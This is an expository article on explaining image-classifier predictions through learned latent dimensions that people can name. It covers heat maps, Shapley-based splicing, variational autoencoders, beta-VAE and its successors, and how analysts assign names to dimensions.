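# Explaining model predictions through learned dimensions that people can name

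## The problem, the procedure and the terms

A model that classifies images takes in thousands of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and no single number means much to a person. One way to explain its predictions is to use a second network that compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, called a learned representation. The designers try to train this network so that each number follows one property that people can name, such as colour, brightness or size. The explanation then lists how much each property contributed to the prediction. This method belongs to interpretable machine learning, which *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes as translating what a machine has learned into a language humans can understand.

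### What a heat map leaves open

The usual way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the most influence on the output. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) ranks it as the most common presentation of its kind. The simplest version, the saliency map, needs one calculation, the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large gradients appear bright. These maps tend to be noisy, and a popular alternative called Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel of that layer to get one weight per channel, takes the weighted sum of the channels and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse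 map of the regions that support the class.

When a classifier labels a bird photograph "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker, the heat map marks the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out that a user still cannot tell whether the colour of the eye and stripe led to the label, or their shape, or both, or how much these parts mattered compared with the feathers. Maps for other birds almost always marked the head or upper body too, so they tell a user little about why the model chose one species over another. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe the same problem with a red sports car that a model labels "positive". The highlighted pixels fit "car", "red" and "sporty"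 equally well, but each reading leads to different expectations about how the model would label a red van or a grey sports car.

Experiments with users partly support this. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds of heat map on 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. How much the maps helped people understand the model varied widely between scenarios, and the researchers concluded that the field needs a different kind of information more than it needs better maps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found some benefits, but also many null results and some cases where the maps made things worse. Müller attributes this partly to heat maps showing where a model attends but not what it does with the information there. These findings are not evidence that named properties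 would serve people better, which would need separate studies.

### The procedure in four steps

Suppose a data set consists of 64 by 64 pixel images in three colour channels, each showing one plain shape on a black background. The shapes differ only in hue (where the colour lies on the range from red to violet), brightness and size. Each image contains 12,288 numbers, though three would be enough to generate it. If a classifier accepts bright shapes and rejects dark ones, a heat map with one value per pixel would highlight the shape, but it would highlight much the same pixels for a classifier that depended on hue.

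The alternative runs as follows.

1. An encoder, which is a network that turns an input into a code, reduces the image to a few numbers. Each of them is a latent dimension.
2. An analyst establishes what each dimension means, for instance by changing it and looking at the images that result.
3. The analyst computes how each dimension affects the classifier's prediction.
4. A user sees the outcome in words or pictures: "accepted, because of its brightness".

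de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, carry out the third step by splicing. They take the code of the image in question, keep some of its values, and fill in the rest from the code of another image. A decoder, the network that rebuilds an input from a code, turns the spliced code into a picture, and the classifier judges that picture. Say that half of the shapes are bright and the classifier returns 1 for those and 0 for the others. For a bright shape, borrowing the hue of other images leaves the score at 1. Borrowing their brightness lowers it to 0.5 on average, so brightness gets the credit.

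When properties interact, the credit due to each depends on the order in which they are replaced. If the classifier accepts only shapes that are both bright and large, and half of the images are bright and half are large, independently of each other, then replacing the brightness of a bright, large shape lowers the average score from 1 to 0.5. If the shape's size has already been replaced, replacing its brightness lowers the score only from 0.5 to 0.25. De Mijolla and colleagues therefore average over all orders by the Shapley rule, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

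The procedure therefore needs an encoder, usually a decoder, and access to the inputs and outputs of the model to be explained. The decoder turns codes back into images, which an image classifier needs as input. Some variants do without a decoder. *Latent SHAP* (2022) requires only a one-way map from the input to readable features, and models the statistical relation between the two. Where there is a decoder, its quality limits the explanation, because the procedure explains the classifier's output on rebuilt images rather than on the originals. If the decoder blurs away a fine texture that the classifier relies on, no dimension can receive credit for that texture, so it is worth comparing the classifier's predictions on the original and rebuilt images before trusting the explanation.

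de Mijolla and colleagues tried the method on a problem with a known answer. They used dSprites, a collection of synthetic white shapes that vary in shape, size, orientation and position, and a hand-written rule that sorts each image by the number of white pixels in its top half. The explanation gave the credit to vertical position and size, and almost none to shape, orientation or horizontal position, as it should. A pixel map could not have told shape from size. This is a sanity check on toy data, of course, where the properties are few and a code for them already existed.

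All of the above is post hoc explanation, meaning that the analyst explains a model that was already trained without explanation in mind. The classifier never receives the code. One can also build a model that predicts through the dimensions. For example, it could compute hue, brightness and size, then use a weighted sum of the three to give the answer. The explanation is then the list of values and weights. A concept bottleneck model has this form, since it first predicts named concepts and then derives its answer from those alone.

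Post hoc methods work on models already in use, but Marconato and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the extracted concepts hold the same information as the model's internal representation, so the explanation may misdescribe how the model reached its output. Predicting through the dimensions avoids this problem in principle, but it requires training a new model. A weight on "brightness" also explains a prediction only if that dimension actually represents brightness.

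### Factors, codes and the variational autoencoder

A factor of variation is a property that varies across the data and helps to produce them. In the shape images, the factors are hue, brightness and size. For natural photographs, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives pose, content, the location of objects and lighting as examples. Factors belong to the world or to the program that drew the pictures. The latent dimensions of the code that a network has learned may or may not match them.

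Researchers commonly use a latent traversal to find out what a latent dimension represents. They change that dimension in small steps, hold the others fixed, and decode each version into an image. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, did this with a 200-number code for faces. Changing the number for lighting produced the same face lit from different directions, as his training procedure was designed to do. Traversals also reveal failures. In a code for handwritten digits that de Mijolla and colleagues used, stroke thickness and the size of the hole in the digit changed together, which means the code is entangled. They warn that entanglement can slightly corrupt the explanation.

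Many of these codes come from a variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). In an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder trained with it reconstructs the input from that code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension, instead of a single value. Training draws a random number $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, sets $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, and passes $z$ to the decoder. This formula lets the training algorithm adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by their gradients despite the randomness. The model also has a prior, which is the distribution that the codes should roughly follow before one has seen any particular image. The standard choice is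 a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension and no correlation between dimensions.

For each image $x$, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, $p(x|z)$ the decoder's distribution over images and $p(z)$ the prior. The quantity $\mathcal{L}(x)$ can never exceed the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the image, hence its name, the evidence lower bound.

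The expectation is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder, given codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, makes the original image likely. With Gaussian pixel noise it comes down to the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, with a minus sign, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows. The Kullback-Leibler term measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image departs from the prior, and for Gaussians each dimension contributes

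$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

A dimension with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image adds nothing to the Kullback-Leibler term and gives the decoder no information. One that places an image precisely, at $\mu = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, adds about 3.8. Precision is therefore worthwhile only where it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to this term. Brightness affects every pixel of a shape, so encoding it precisely will normally be worthwhile, whereas encoding a property that alters two or three pixels may not be. The same textbook explains that without the Kullback-Leibler term, the encoder could shrink its bell curves to points, which would make the model an ordinary autoencoder.

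The objective rewards good reconstruction from codes that stay close to the prior. Neither of its terms refers to hue, brightness or size, so a code that blends hue with brightness can score as well as one that separates them. One attempt to encourage separation is the beta-VAE, a variant that puts more weight on the Kullback-Leibler term.

### Independent, disentangled, understandable

A code can be disentangled, semantically meaningful or statistically independent without having the other two properties. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the search for "disentangled, semantically meaningful, statistically independent and causal factors" as if all four properties went together. They often do, which is perhaps why the literature conflates them.

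Dimensions are statistically independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the others across the data set. Suppose that hue and brightness vary independently in the shape images, each on a scale where it follows the standard bell curve. A code made of (hue + brightness)/√2 and (hue − brightness)/√2 then also has independent dimensions, because the original values form a round cloud and the code only measures it along axes turned by 45 degrees. Yet changing hue alone changes both dimensions of the code, and people have no word for hue minus brightness.

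A representation is disentangled if each factor of variation changes its own latent dimension and no other. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) calls this the key intuition and notes that no formal definition was widely accepted at the time. Several formal definitions now exist. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) in essence require a mapping from the true factors to the learned code in which each piece of the code depends only on its own factor. They identify factors by how each affects the image, so the factors may be correlated.

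Suppose most of the large shapes in a dataset are red. One learned dimension responds only to hue and another only to size, but each records its property on a scrambled scale, so that neighbouring hues have distant values. The dimensions are disentangled, because recolouring a shape without resizing it would change only one of them. They are not independent, because large shapes are mostly red, and the scrambled scales make them impossible for a person to read. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement allows this scrambling. For dimensions that a person can name, they also require each one to rise or fall steadily with its property.

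Whitney calls a code understandable if a person can predict how a change in the data would change the code, and how a change in the code would change the data. Such a code can still be entangled and have correlated dimensions. For example, one dimension might be the size of a shape and another the total light it gives off. Both are easy to understand, but total light depends on brightness as well as size, so the code is entangled. Larger shapes also give off more light, so the two dimensions are correlated.

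Distinguishing these properties is useful in practice because they have different sources. Someone who adds a thousand large red shapes to the collection can destroy independence without changing the encoder. Disentanglement survives such a change because it concerns the mapping from factors to code. Understanding depends on the reader. Marconato and colleagues give the example of colour-blind observers, who may be unable to distinguish wavelengths that helped produce the image. Some factors also have no human name. Whitney imagines videos in which each pixel's hue shifts by an amount proportional to the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled code would match this rule perfectly, but a table of English names and colour shifts would help viewers more.

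### Origins

The earliest work sought statistically independent components. In 1989 Horace Barlow and two co-workers proposed a way to find factorial codes, which have such components and preserve all the information in the data, by minimising the sum of the components' entropies. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training a predictor for each feature detector to predict its output from the outputs of the other detectors, while training the detector to make its output as hard to predict as possible. Through the 1990s researchers used independent component analysis for the same purpose, at first on data that mix their sources linearly.

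The shift towards factors of variation is clearest in *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent that was published in a journal in 2013. They observed that the factors behind real data tend to change independently, and only a few at a time from one moment to the next. They also distinguished disentangling these factors from the older goal of invariance, in which features ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task. Since one seldom knows in advance what will be irrelevant, they preferred to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as practical. They believed this would have to be done using the data itself, in vast quantities and without labels.

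## Learning dimensions from unlabelled data

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, tried to separate factors by training only on images, without labels, a list of factors or the number of factors. They changed one number in the variational autoencoder to limit how much information the code can carry about each image. They hypothesized that, under this limit, the most efficient description of an image gives each independent factor its own dimension.

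### The beta-VAE objective

The derivation begins with a constraint. The model should reconstruct images as well as possible while the encoder's distribution for each image stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the prior:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) < \epsilon$$

The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective with a non-negative multiplier $\beta$:

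$$\mathcal{F} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\left(D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) - \epsilon\right)$$

For a given $\beta$ the product $\beta\epsilon$ is a constant, so dropping it does not change which encoder and decoder are best. This leaves the beta-VAE objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

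With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary variational autoencoder, and a larger $\beta$ corresponds to a tighter limit. The right limit depends on the data and the network, so Higgins and colleagues could not calculate the best $\beta$ in advance and searched for it instead.

The effect of $\beta$ is easiest to see in a single latent dimension. If the encoder places an image at $\mu = 1.5$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, then by the formula given earlier, the dimension contributes ½(2.25 + 0.04 + 3.22 − 1), or 2.254 nats, to the Kullback-Leibler term. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) At $\beta = 4$, this contribution lowers the objective by 9.02. Encoding the image this way therefore improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 9.02.

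Whether the code records a property depends largely on how many pixels the property changes. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the decoder assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a pixel that is wrong by 0.1 lowers the reconstruction term by 0.5 nats. A code without brightness that gets 400 pixels wrong by that much loses 200 nats, far more than the penalty for a precise dimension. A small notch in the edge of the shape might affect three pixels, for a loss of 1.5 nats. The encoder can reduce the penalty for recording the notch by raising $\sigma$, but only up to a point. With a linear decoder, the best code omits a property when ignoring it loses less than $\beta/2$ nats on average. The code would therefore keep a rough record of the notch at $\beta = 1$, where the threshold is 0.5 nats, and omit it at $\beta = 4$, where the threshold is 2 nats.

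Higgins and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ sometimes made the model lose factors that change the pixels only slightly. If a classifier sorts shapes by a small notch, a code that leaves out the notch cannot explain the classifier's decisions.

### Why a tighter code can separate factors

A tight code will be selective, but that doesn't explain why it might also give each factor its own dimension. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) offer an account in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. They treat each latent dimension as a noisy channel that transmits $\mu$ with noise of size $\sigma$. When the limit is tight, the distributions for different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes mistakes one image for another. These mistakes add least to the reconstruction error when images with neighbouring codes look alike, so training favours codes in which a small change in the code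 produces a small change in the image.

They illustrated this with images of a single blurred spot at different positions on a black canvas. A plain variational autoencoder spread the spot's two coordinates over four dimensions, and at some points a tiny change in the code moved the spot a long way or produced two spots. With $\beta = 150$ the model used two dimensions, and changing either one moved the spot smoothly.

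Smoothness alone does not prevent a code from mixing factors. Rotating a code by 45 degrees, as with the sum and difference of hue and brightness in the earlier example, leaves it just as smooth. Burgess and colleagues point to the encoder's noise, which is independent in each dimension. The model can therefore choose different precisions for different dimensions, but not for directions that run diagonally between them.

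Suppose that good reconstruction needs brightness to within $\sigma = 0.1$ and hue only to within $\sigma = 0.5$. If the codes for the whole data set follow the prior, the average penalty on a dimension simplifies to $-\ln\sigma$. Separate dimensions for brightness and hue then have a total penalty of 2.30 + 0.69 = 3.00 nats. In the turned code, noise in either dimension disturbs brightness, and the smallest penalty that keeps brightness accurate to 0.1 comes from setting $\sigma = 0.1$ in both, for a total of 4.61 nats. The objective multiplies the difference of 1.61 nats by $\beta$, giving 6.4 at $\beta = 4$, so a higher $\beta$ favours separate dimensions more strongly.

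This mechanism works only if the factors differ in how much they matter for reconstruction. Burgess and colleagues tested whether they do by giving a decoder the true factors of the dSprites images, with a learned amount of noise added to each, and slowly raising the total information from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the decoder received information only about position. Size began to appear at about 6 nats, the reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4, and rotation was visible by 23.8.

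Horizontal and vertical position, however, always received equal amounts. When two factors are equally important, a rotated code is penalised no more than an aligned one, so the mechanism doesn't explain why a dimension would follow horizontal position instead of a diagonal. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless found that their position dimensions lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes. They call such alignment very common but not guaranteed. A possible reason is that the prior favours independent dimensions. The positions in this data set fill a square, so horizontal and vertical position are independent but the diagonal coordinates are not.

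### The 2017 experiments

The main test used all 737,280 images in dSprites, which cover every combination of three shapes, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. Higgins and colleagues trained a beta-VAE with ten latent dimensions and $\beta = 4$. To score it, they gave a simple classifier the codes of images that shared one factor and measured how often it correctly identified that factor. The beta-VAE scored 99.23%, compared with 61.58% for a plain variational autoencoder with the same architecture. InfoGAN, a rival method from 2016, scored 73.5%, and principal component analysis (PCA), a classical technique that finds the directions in which the data vary most, scored 84.9%. A network trained with information about the factors scored 99.3%.

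In the beta-VAE, separate dimensions followed horizontal position, vertical position and size. Two more followed rotation, behaving roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle. That is a sensible way to record something circular, but an explanation in terms of rotation would have to combine the credit given to both. In the plain model, all dimensions except one mixed at least two factors.

The 99.23% warrants caution for several reasons. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores. They did this to exclude a few runs in which training had failed, but it also leaves out how often an ordinary run separates the factors poorly. The score did not cover shape, which had no dimension of its own. PCA also scored higher than two deep networks, although Higgins and colleagues note that PCA's components do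 not generally match the factors.

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) later repeated the comparison with the same kind of score but a different classifier. The beta-VAE with $\beta = 4$ scored 80.7%, slightly below the plain model's 81.3%, and reached 95.7% only at $\beta = 60$. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) reported a beta-VAE that ignored rotation completely and still scored 100%. The original 2017 result is therefore stronger evidence that a beta-VAE can separate simple factors than that it does so reliably at a particular setting.

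The experiments on photographs had no such score, because nobody knows the full list of factors behind a photograph. Higgins and colleagues trained a beta-VAE with 32 latent dimensions and $\beta = 250$ on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and inspected the latent traversals. One dimension changed skin colour and another the saturation of the image. Others changed the direction of the head, the facial expression and the hairstyle. In the plain model, the direction of the head changed together with expression, glasses and gender.

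Another dimension of the beta-VAE turned an elderly man into a younger woman. Kumar and colleagues warn that properties with no necessary connection can be correlated in a collection of faces, for instance if it contains many more smiling men than smiling women. A similar imbalance in age may have produced this dimension. If a classifier's output depended on this dimension, the explanation would not show whether age or gender was responsible.

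### Choosing β and the size of the code

Higgins and colleagues found that separation rises and then falls as $\beta$ grows. If $\beta$ is too low, the code has so much capacity that there is no pressure to keep factors separate. If $\beta$ is too high, the code cannot hold all the factors and compresses several into one dimension. Larger codes needed a higher $\beta$.

To compare settings, they multiply $\beta$ by the number of latent dimensions and divide it by the number of input values. This gives about 0.01 for the shapes (4 × 10 / 4,096) and about 0.65 for the CelebA faces (250 × 32 / 12,288), so input and latent sizes do not explain the whole difference in $\beta$. The two decoders also used different noise models, which changes the scale of the reconstruction term, so a $\beta$ that works on one data set is a poor guide to what will work on another.

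A larger $\beta$ can also reduce image quality. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on the shapes, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 60 increased the reconstruction error per pixel from 0.0017 to 0.0113, and every image the decoder produced looked like "a hazy blob". On CelebA, they also used a simple classifier to predict labelled attributes from the code. When $\beta$ rose from 1 to 8, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 63.7% for wavy hair and from 83.9% to 80.5% for gender.

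If labels exist for a few factors, one can train models with several values of $\beta$ and keep the model with the best separation score. Otherwise, Higgins and colleagues recommend looking at traversals, which led to nearly the same choice of $\beta$ on the shapes. Kim and Mnih consider this too slow and subjective for comparing methods, since one would have to inspect many starting images and training runs. Both ways of choosing $\beta$ rely on a person's knowledge of the factors, even though the training itself uses no labels.

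How well a model separates dimensions also depends on the data. When Higgins and colleagues removed some of the shape images so that neighbouring positions, sizes and rotations were further apart, separation became worse. Separation still worked with a subset of about 55% of the images that kept the small steps, so having fewer images was not the only reason for the decline.

### InfoGAN

InfoGAN, the 2016 rival, takes almost the opposite approach to information. It builds on the generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to make that harder. Nothing in this contest requires any single input number to have a clear effect on the image. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, reserve a few of the inputs as a code $c$ and train another network, $Q$, to recover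 $c$ from the finished image. The generator gets a reward when $Q$ succeeds, which raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the image $x$:

$$I(c;x) \geq \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(c|x)\right] + H(c)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the code before anyone has seen the image, and it is constant here.

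For handwritten digits, InfoGAN was given one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. Each of the ten values came to represent mostly one digit, so matching values to digits classified the images with 5% error. The continuous codes controlled slant and width. On computer-generated faces, InfoGAN learned codes for pose, elevation and lighting, and also for face width, which nobody had labelled.

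But choosing a ten-valued code requires knowing that there are ten digits, and training is unstable. Kim and Mnih tested a more stable version on the shape images, with one code for each known factor. Its separation scores were low, and its best run captured only size properly. They had not tuned the network's architecture much, which might partly explain the failure.

### Penalising dependence between dimensions

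InfoGAN rewards information about the image, whereas the beta-VAE penalises it. Kim and Mnih concluded that the penalty on information might be unnecessary for separation and that another part of the Kullback-Leibler term was probably doing the useful work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (a different Chen), identified the parts. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole data set, which is the average of the encoder's distributions for all images, and let $q(z_j)$ be the same for dimension $j$ alone. Adding and subtracting the logarithms of $q(z)$ and of the product of all $q(z_j)$ splits the average Kullback-Leibler term exactly:

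$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)\right] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{KL}\left(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\right)$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information the code contains about the image. The middle term, the total correlation, measures how strongly the dimensions depend on one another and is zero when they are independent. For two Gaussian dimensions with correlation $\rho$, it equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.83 nats when $\rho = 0.9$. The final sum measures how far the distribution of each dimension, taken alone, is from its Gaussian prior.

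A beta-VAE multiplies all of these by $\beta$. This penalizes dependence between the dimensions, but it also penalizes information about the image in the code, so reconstructions get worse. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE applies $\beta$ only to the total correlation and leaves the other parts at their normal weight. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary objective and subtracts an extra $\gamma$ times the total correlation. The two objectives are the same when $\gamma = \beta - 1$, as *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) points out.

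Computing $q(z)$ exactly would require a pass through the entire data set for every code, so FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE estimate the total correlation, each in a different way. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each dimension separately across the batch. If hue and size always go together in the real codes, the shuffled batch will contain combinations that never occur in the real one. A discriminator learns to tell the batches apart. If $D(z)$ is its estimated probability that a code is unshuffled, the average of $\log\left(D(z)/(1-D(z))\right)$ over real codes approximates the total correlation. Kim and Mnih found that this estimate was consistently too low, though the true value still fell during training. The β-TCVAE needs no extra network, but its estimate is also biased. It estimates $q(z)$ from the images in the current batch, with weights that correct for the fact that a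 code is far more probable under its own image than under any other.

Targeting the total correlation improved the trade-off between separation and reconstruction. On the shapes, FactorVAE reached an average separation score of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the best beta-VAE, at about the same reconstruction error. Kim and Mnih used their own new score, which does not reward a model for ignoring a factor. Both methods still had trouble with rotation, and neither captured shape reliably. Kim and Mnih attribute the problem with shape partly to using continuous dimensions for a property with only three values. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) has since combined the total correlation penalty with codes whose dimensions each take one of a fixed set of values.

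Chen and colleagues trained many copies of each model from different random starting points. The β-TCVAE had the highest median score, and half of its runs did well, but the rest could still perform poorly. They also removed the penalty on mutual information and saw no significant difference. This supports their view that total correlation matters most, and it suggests that the penalty does little harm at its normal weight. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls the role of mutual information in separating factors controversial.

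Chen and colleagues report that the β-TCVAE learned fifteen attributes from CelebA without labels. They include hue, brightness, contrast and skin colour, which are close to the terms one would want in an explanation. However, some attributes shared a dimension, such as one with a moustache at one end and glasses at the other. Saying "this dimension raised the score" would therefore be ambiguous unless the explanation also gave the face's position on it.

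Low total correlation does not guarantee separation. Kim and Mnih note that a code which ignores the image has a total correlation of zero. So does the code made of the sum and difference of hue and brightness, if both follow the bell curve. The penalty can also count against a code that separates properties correctly. If most large shapes in a collection are red, a code with one dimension for hue and one for size has dependent dimensions, so training penalises it. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such dependence on computer-generated faces that differed only in pose, making some combinations of the two pose angles more common than others. The β-TCVAE could still separate the angles, but good runs became less likely. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) proposes partial disentanglement, which drops the requirement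 in FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE that every dimension be independent.

### Penalising covariance, or releasing capacity gradually

Kumar and colleagues use a simpler penalty in their method, DIP-VAE. They compute the covariance matrix $C$ of the codes, which records how the dimensions vary together, and subtract

$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2 + \lambda_d \sum_i \left(C_{ii} - 1\right)^2$$

from the ordinary objective. The weight $\lambda_{od}$ discourages correlation between different dimensions, and $\lambda_d$ keeps the variance of each near 1. A batch of images is enough to estimate $C$, with no discriminator. The drawback is that covariance detects only linear relations. If one dimension were the square of another that follows the bell curve, they would have zero covariance although one determines the other.

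The method has two versions. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the means $\mu$, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to codes with the encoder's noise added. Because DIP-VAE-I forces every mean to vary, it can spread one factor over several dimensions when the code is larger than the number of factors. DIP-VAE-II can leave spare dimensions filled with noise, so it suits the simple shapes better. Kumar and colleagues' results show the difference. Higher separation scores and lower errors are better, and separation scores are comparable only within a data set.

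| Method | Shapes: separation | Shapes: error per pixel | CelebA: separation | CelebA: error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain variational autoencoder | 0.042 | 0.0017 | 0.35 | 0.0876 |
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 0.081 | 0.0032 | 0.48 | 0.0937 |
| Beta-VAE, β = 60 (shapes) or 32 (CelebA) | 0.550 | 0.0113 | 3.72 | 0.1572 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.189 | 0.0018 | 3.69 | 0.0904 |
| DIP-VAE-II, strong penalty | 0.525 | 0.0079 | 3.93 | 0.1477 |

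On the faces, DIP-VAE-I nearly matched the separation of the strong beta-VAE with little more error than the plain model. On the shapes, good separation still meant a much larger error. DIP-VAE-I also reduces correlation between the means, which analysts normally use as the code when explaining predictions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* found that the other penalties made the noisy codes less correlated but generally left the means correlated.

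AnnealedVAE, which Burgess and colleagues derived from their account of noisy channels, penalises any departure from a target amount of information $C$ (here a single number, not the covariance matrix) and raises the target during training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \gamma\,\left|D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) - C\right|$$

They set $\gamma$ to 1,000, high enough to keep the Kullback-Leibler term close to the target, and raised $C$ from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps for the shapes. At first the model can encode only the factor that improves reconstruction most. As the target rises, it encodes other factors, ideally in new dimensions, while those already learned stay separate. Because the final target is large, the finished model can also reproduce detail that a high fixed $\beta$ would suppress.

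On a coloured version of dSprites, the traversals showed separate dimensions for horizontal position, vertical position, size, shape and rotation, and the reconstructions were hard to distinguish from the originals. Colour took up three more dimensions, which Burgess and colleagues describe only as "colour axes", without identifying any as hue or brightness. They present these traversals without separation scores, so the method is difficult to compare with the others on this evidence.

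## Establishing what each dimension means

Training produces a code whose dimensions are identified only by number. An explanation that attributes a prediction to dimension 7 is useless until someone has established what dimension 7 tracks, such as brightness, and a wrong name will mislead readers.

### From a traversal to a name

A ten-dimensional code for images with three factors will usually have more dimensions than it needs, so the analyst first discards those that carry no information. In a variational autoencoder, these are the dimensions that add almost nothing to the Kullback-Leibler term on average over the data set. For image generators without such a term, Zhu, Xu and Tao (*Where and What?*, 2021) move one dimension from −4 to 4 in 50 steps and use an image-recognition network to measure how much each picture differs from the next. They count the dimension as active only if these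 differences add up to at least a set threshold.

Both measures can miss a dimension that matters to the classifier, such as one for a small notch in a shape's edge. Classifiers can react strongly to changes that people hardly see. De Mijolla and colleagues altered a photograph so slightly that it looked the same, yet one classifier changed its answer from "horse" to "ship". Before dropping a weak dimension, it is therefore worth running its decoded traversal through the classifier to check that the score stays flat.

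The analyst then traverses the remaining dimensions. A range from −2 to 2 covers about 95% of the codes if they follow the prior, and beyond it the decoder may produce pictures unlike anything in the data. Several starting images are needed because a traversal shows a dimension's effect only near the starting image's code. For the shape images, good starting points would be a large red shape, a small blue one and a dark green one. If all three become brighter and nothing else changes, "brightness" is a reasonable name to propose. The name should include the direction, for example "brightness, with higher values for brighter shapes".

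So far, the analyst has tested only the decoder. An explanation also depends on the encoder, so the next test uses new images. The analyst takes 20 pairs of images and writes down which image in each pair is brighter before looking at the codes. If the dimension had nothing to do with brightness, it would rank 18 or more pairs correctly about once in 5,000 attempts. The brighter images should not also tend to be larger, or a dimension for size would pass the same test.

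Where labels exist, the analyst can correlate the dimension with every label, including labels for properties not in its name. A correlation of 0.9 with brightness supports the name "brightness", but a further correlation of 0.6 with size means that either the two properties are correlated in the data or the dimension mixes them. A dimension that passes no test should stay in the explanation as "unnamed", because the classifier may still depend on it.

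### Sources of names

Visual inspection by the analyst takes the least effort, and Higgins and colleagues relied on it for data without labels. It reveals some failures well. For example, Zhu and colleagues took a representation of computer-drawn rooms in which one dimension followed the colour of the wall and another the colour of the floor, and rotated its axes. Each new dimension changed both colours together, which a viewer easily notices. However, inspection cannot determine which set of terms is right. Zhu and colleagues point out that one can describe the same colours by their amounts of red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness.

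They also suggest that a dimension is easy to name when it makes a visually simple change to one fixed area of the image, such as the fringe of a face. If so, an analyst will tend to name the most striking local change in a traversal and overlook a fainter one elsewhere. *EigenGAN* (2021) reports a face generator whose "hair colour" dimension also changed the colour of the skin, which an analyst could overlook in this way.

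Domain experts can recognise properties that others would miss, but their words may mean little to the person reading the explanation. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. An expert who knows what a medical image ought to show may also mistake a vague change for a familiar sign, so the test on new images is just as necessary when experts name the dimensions.

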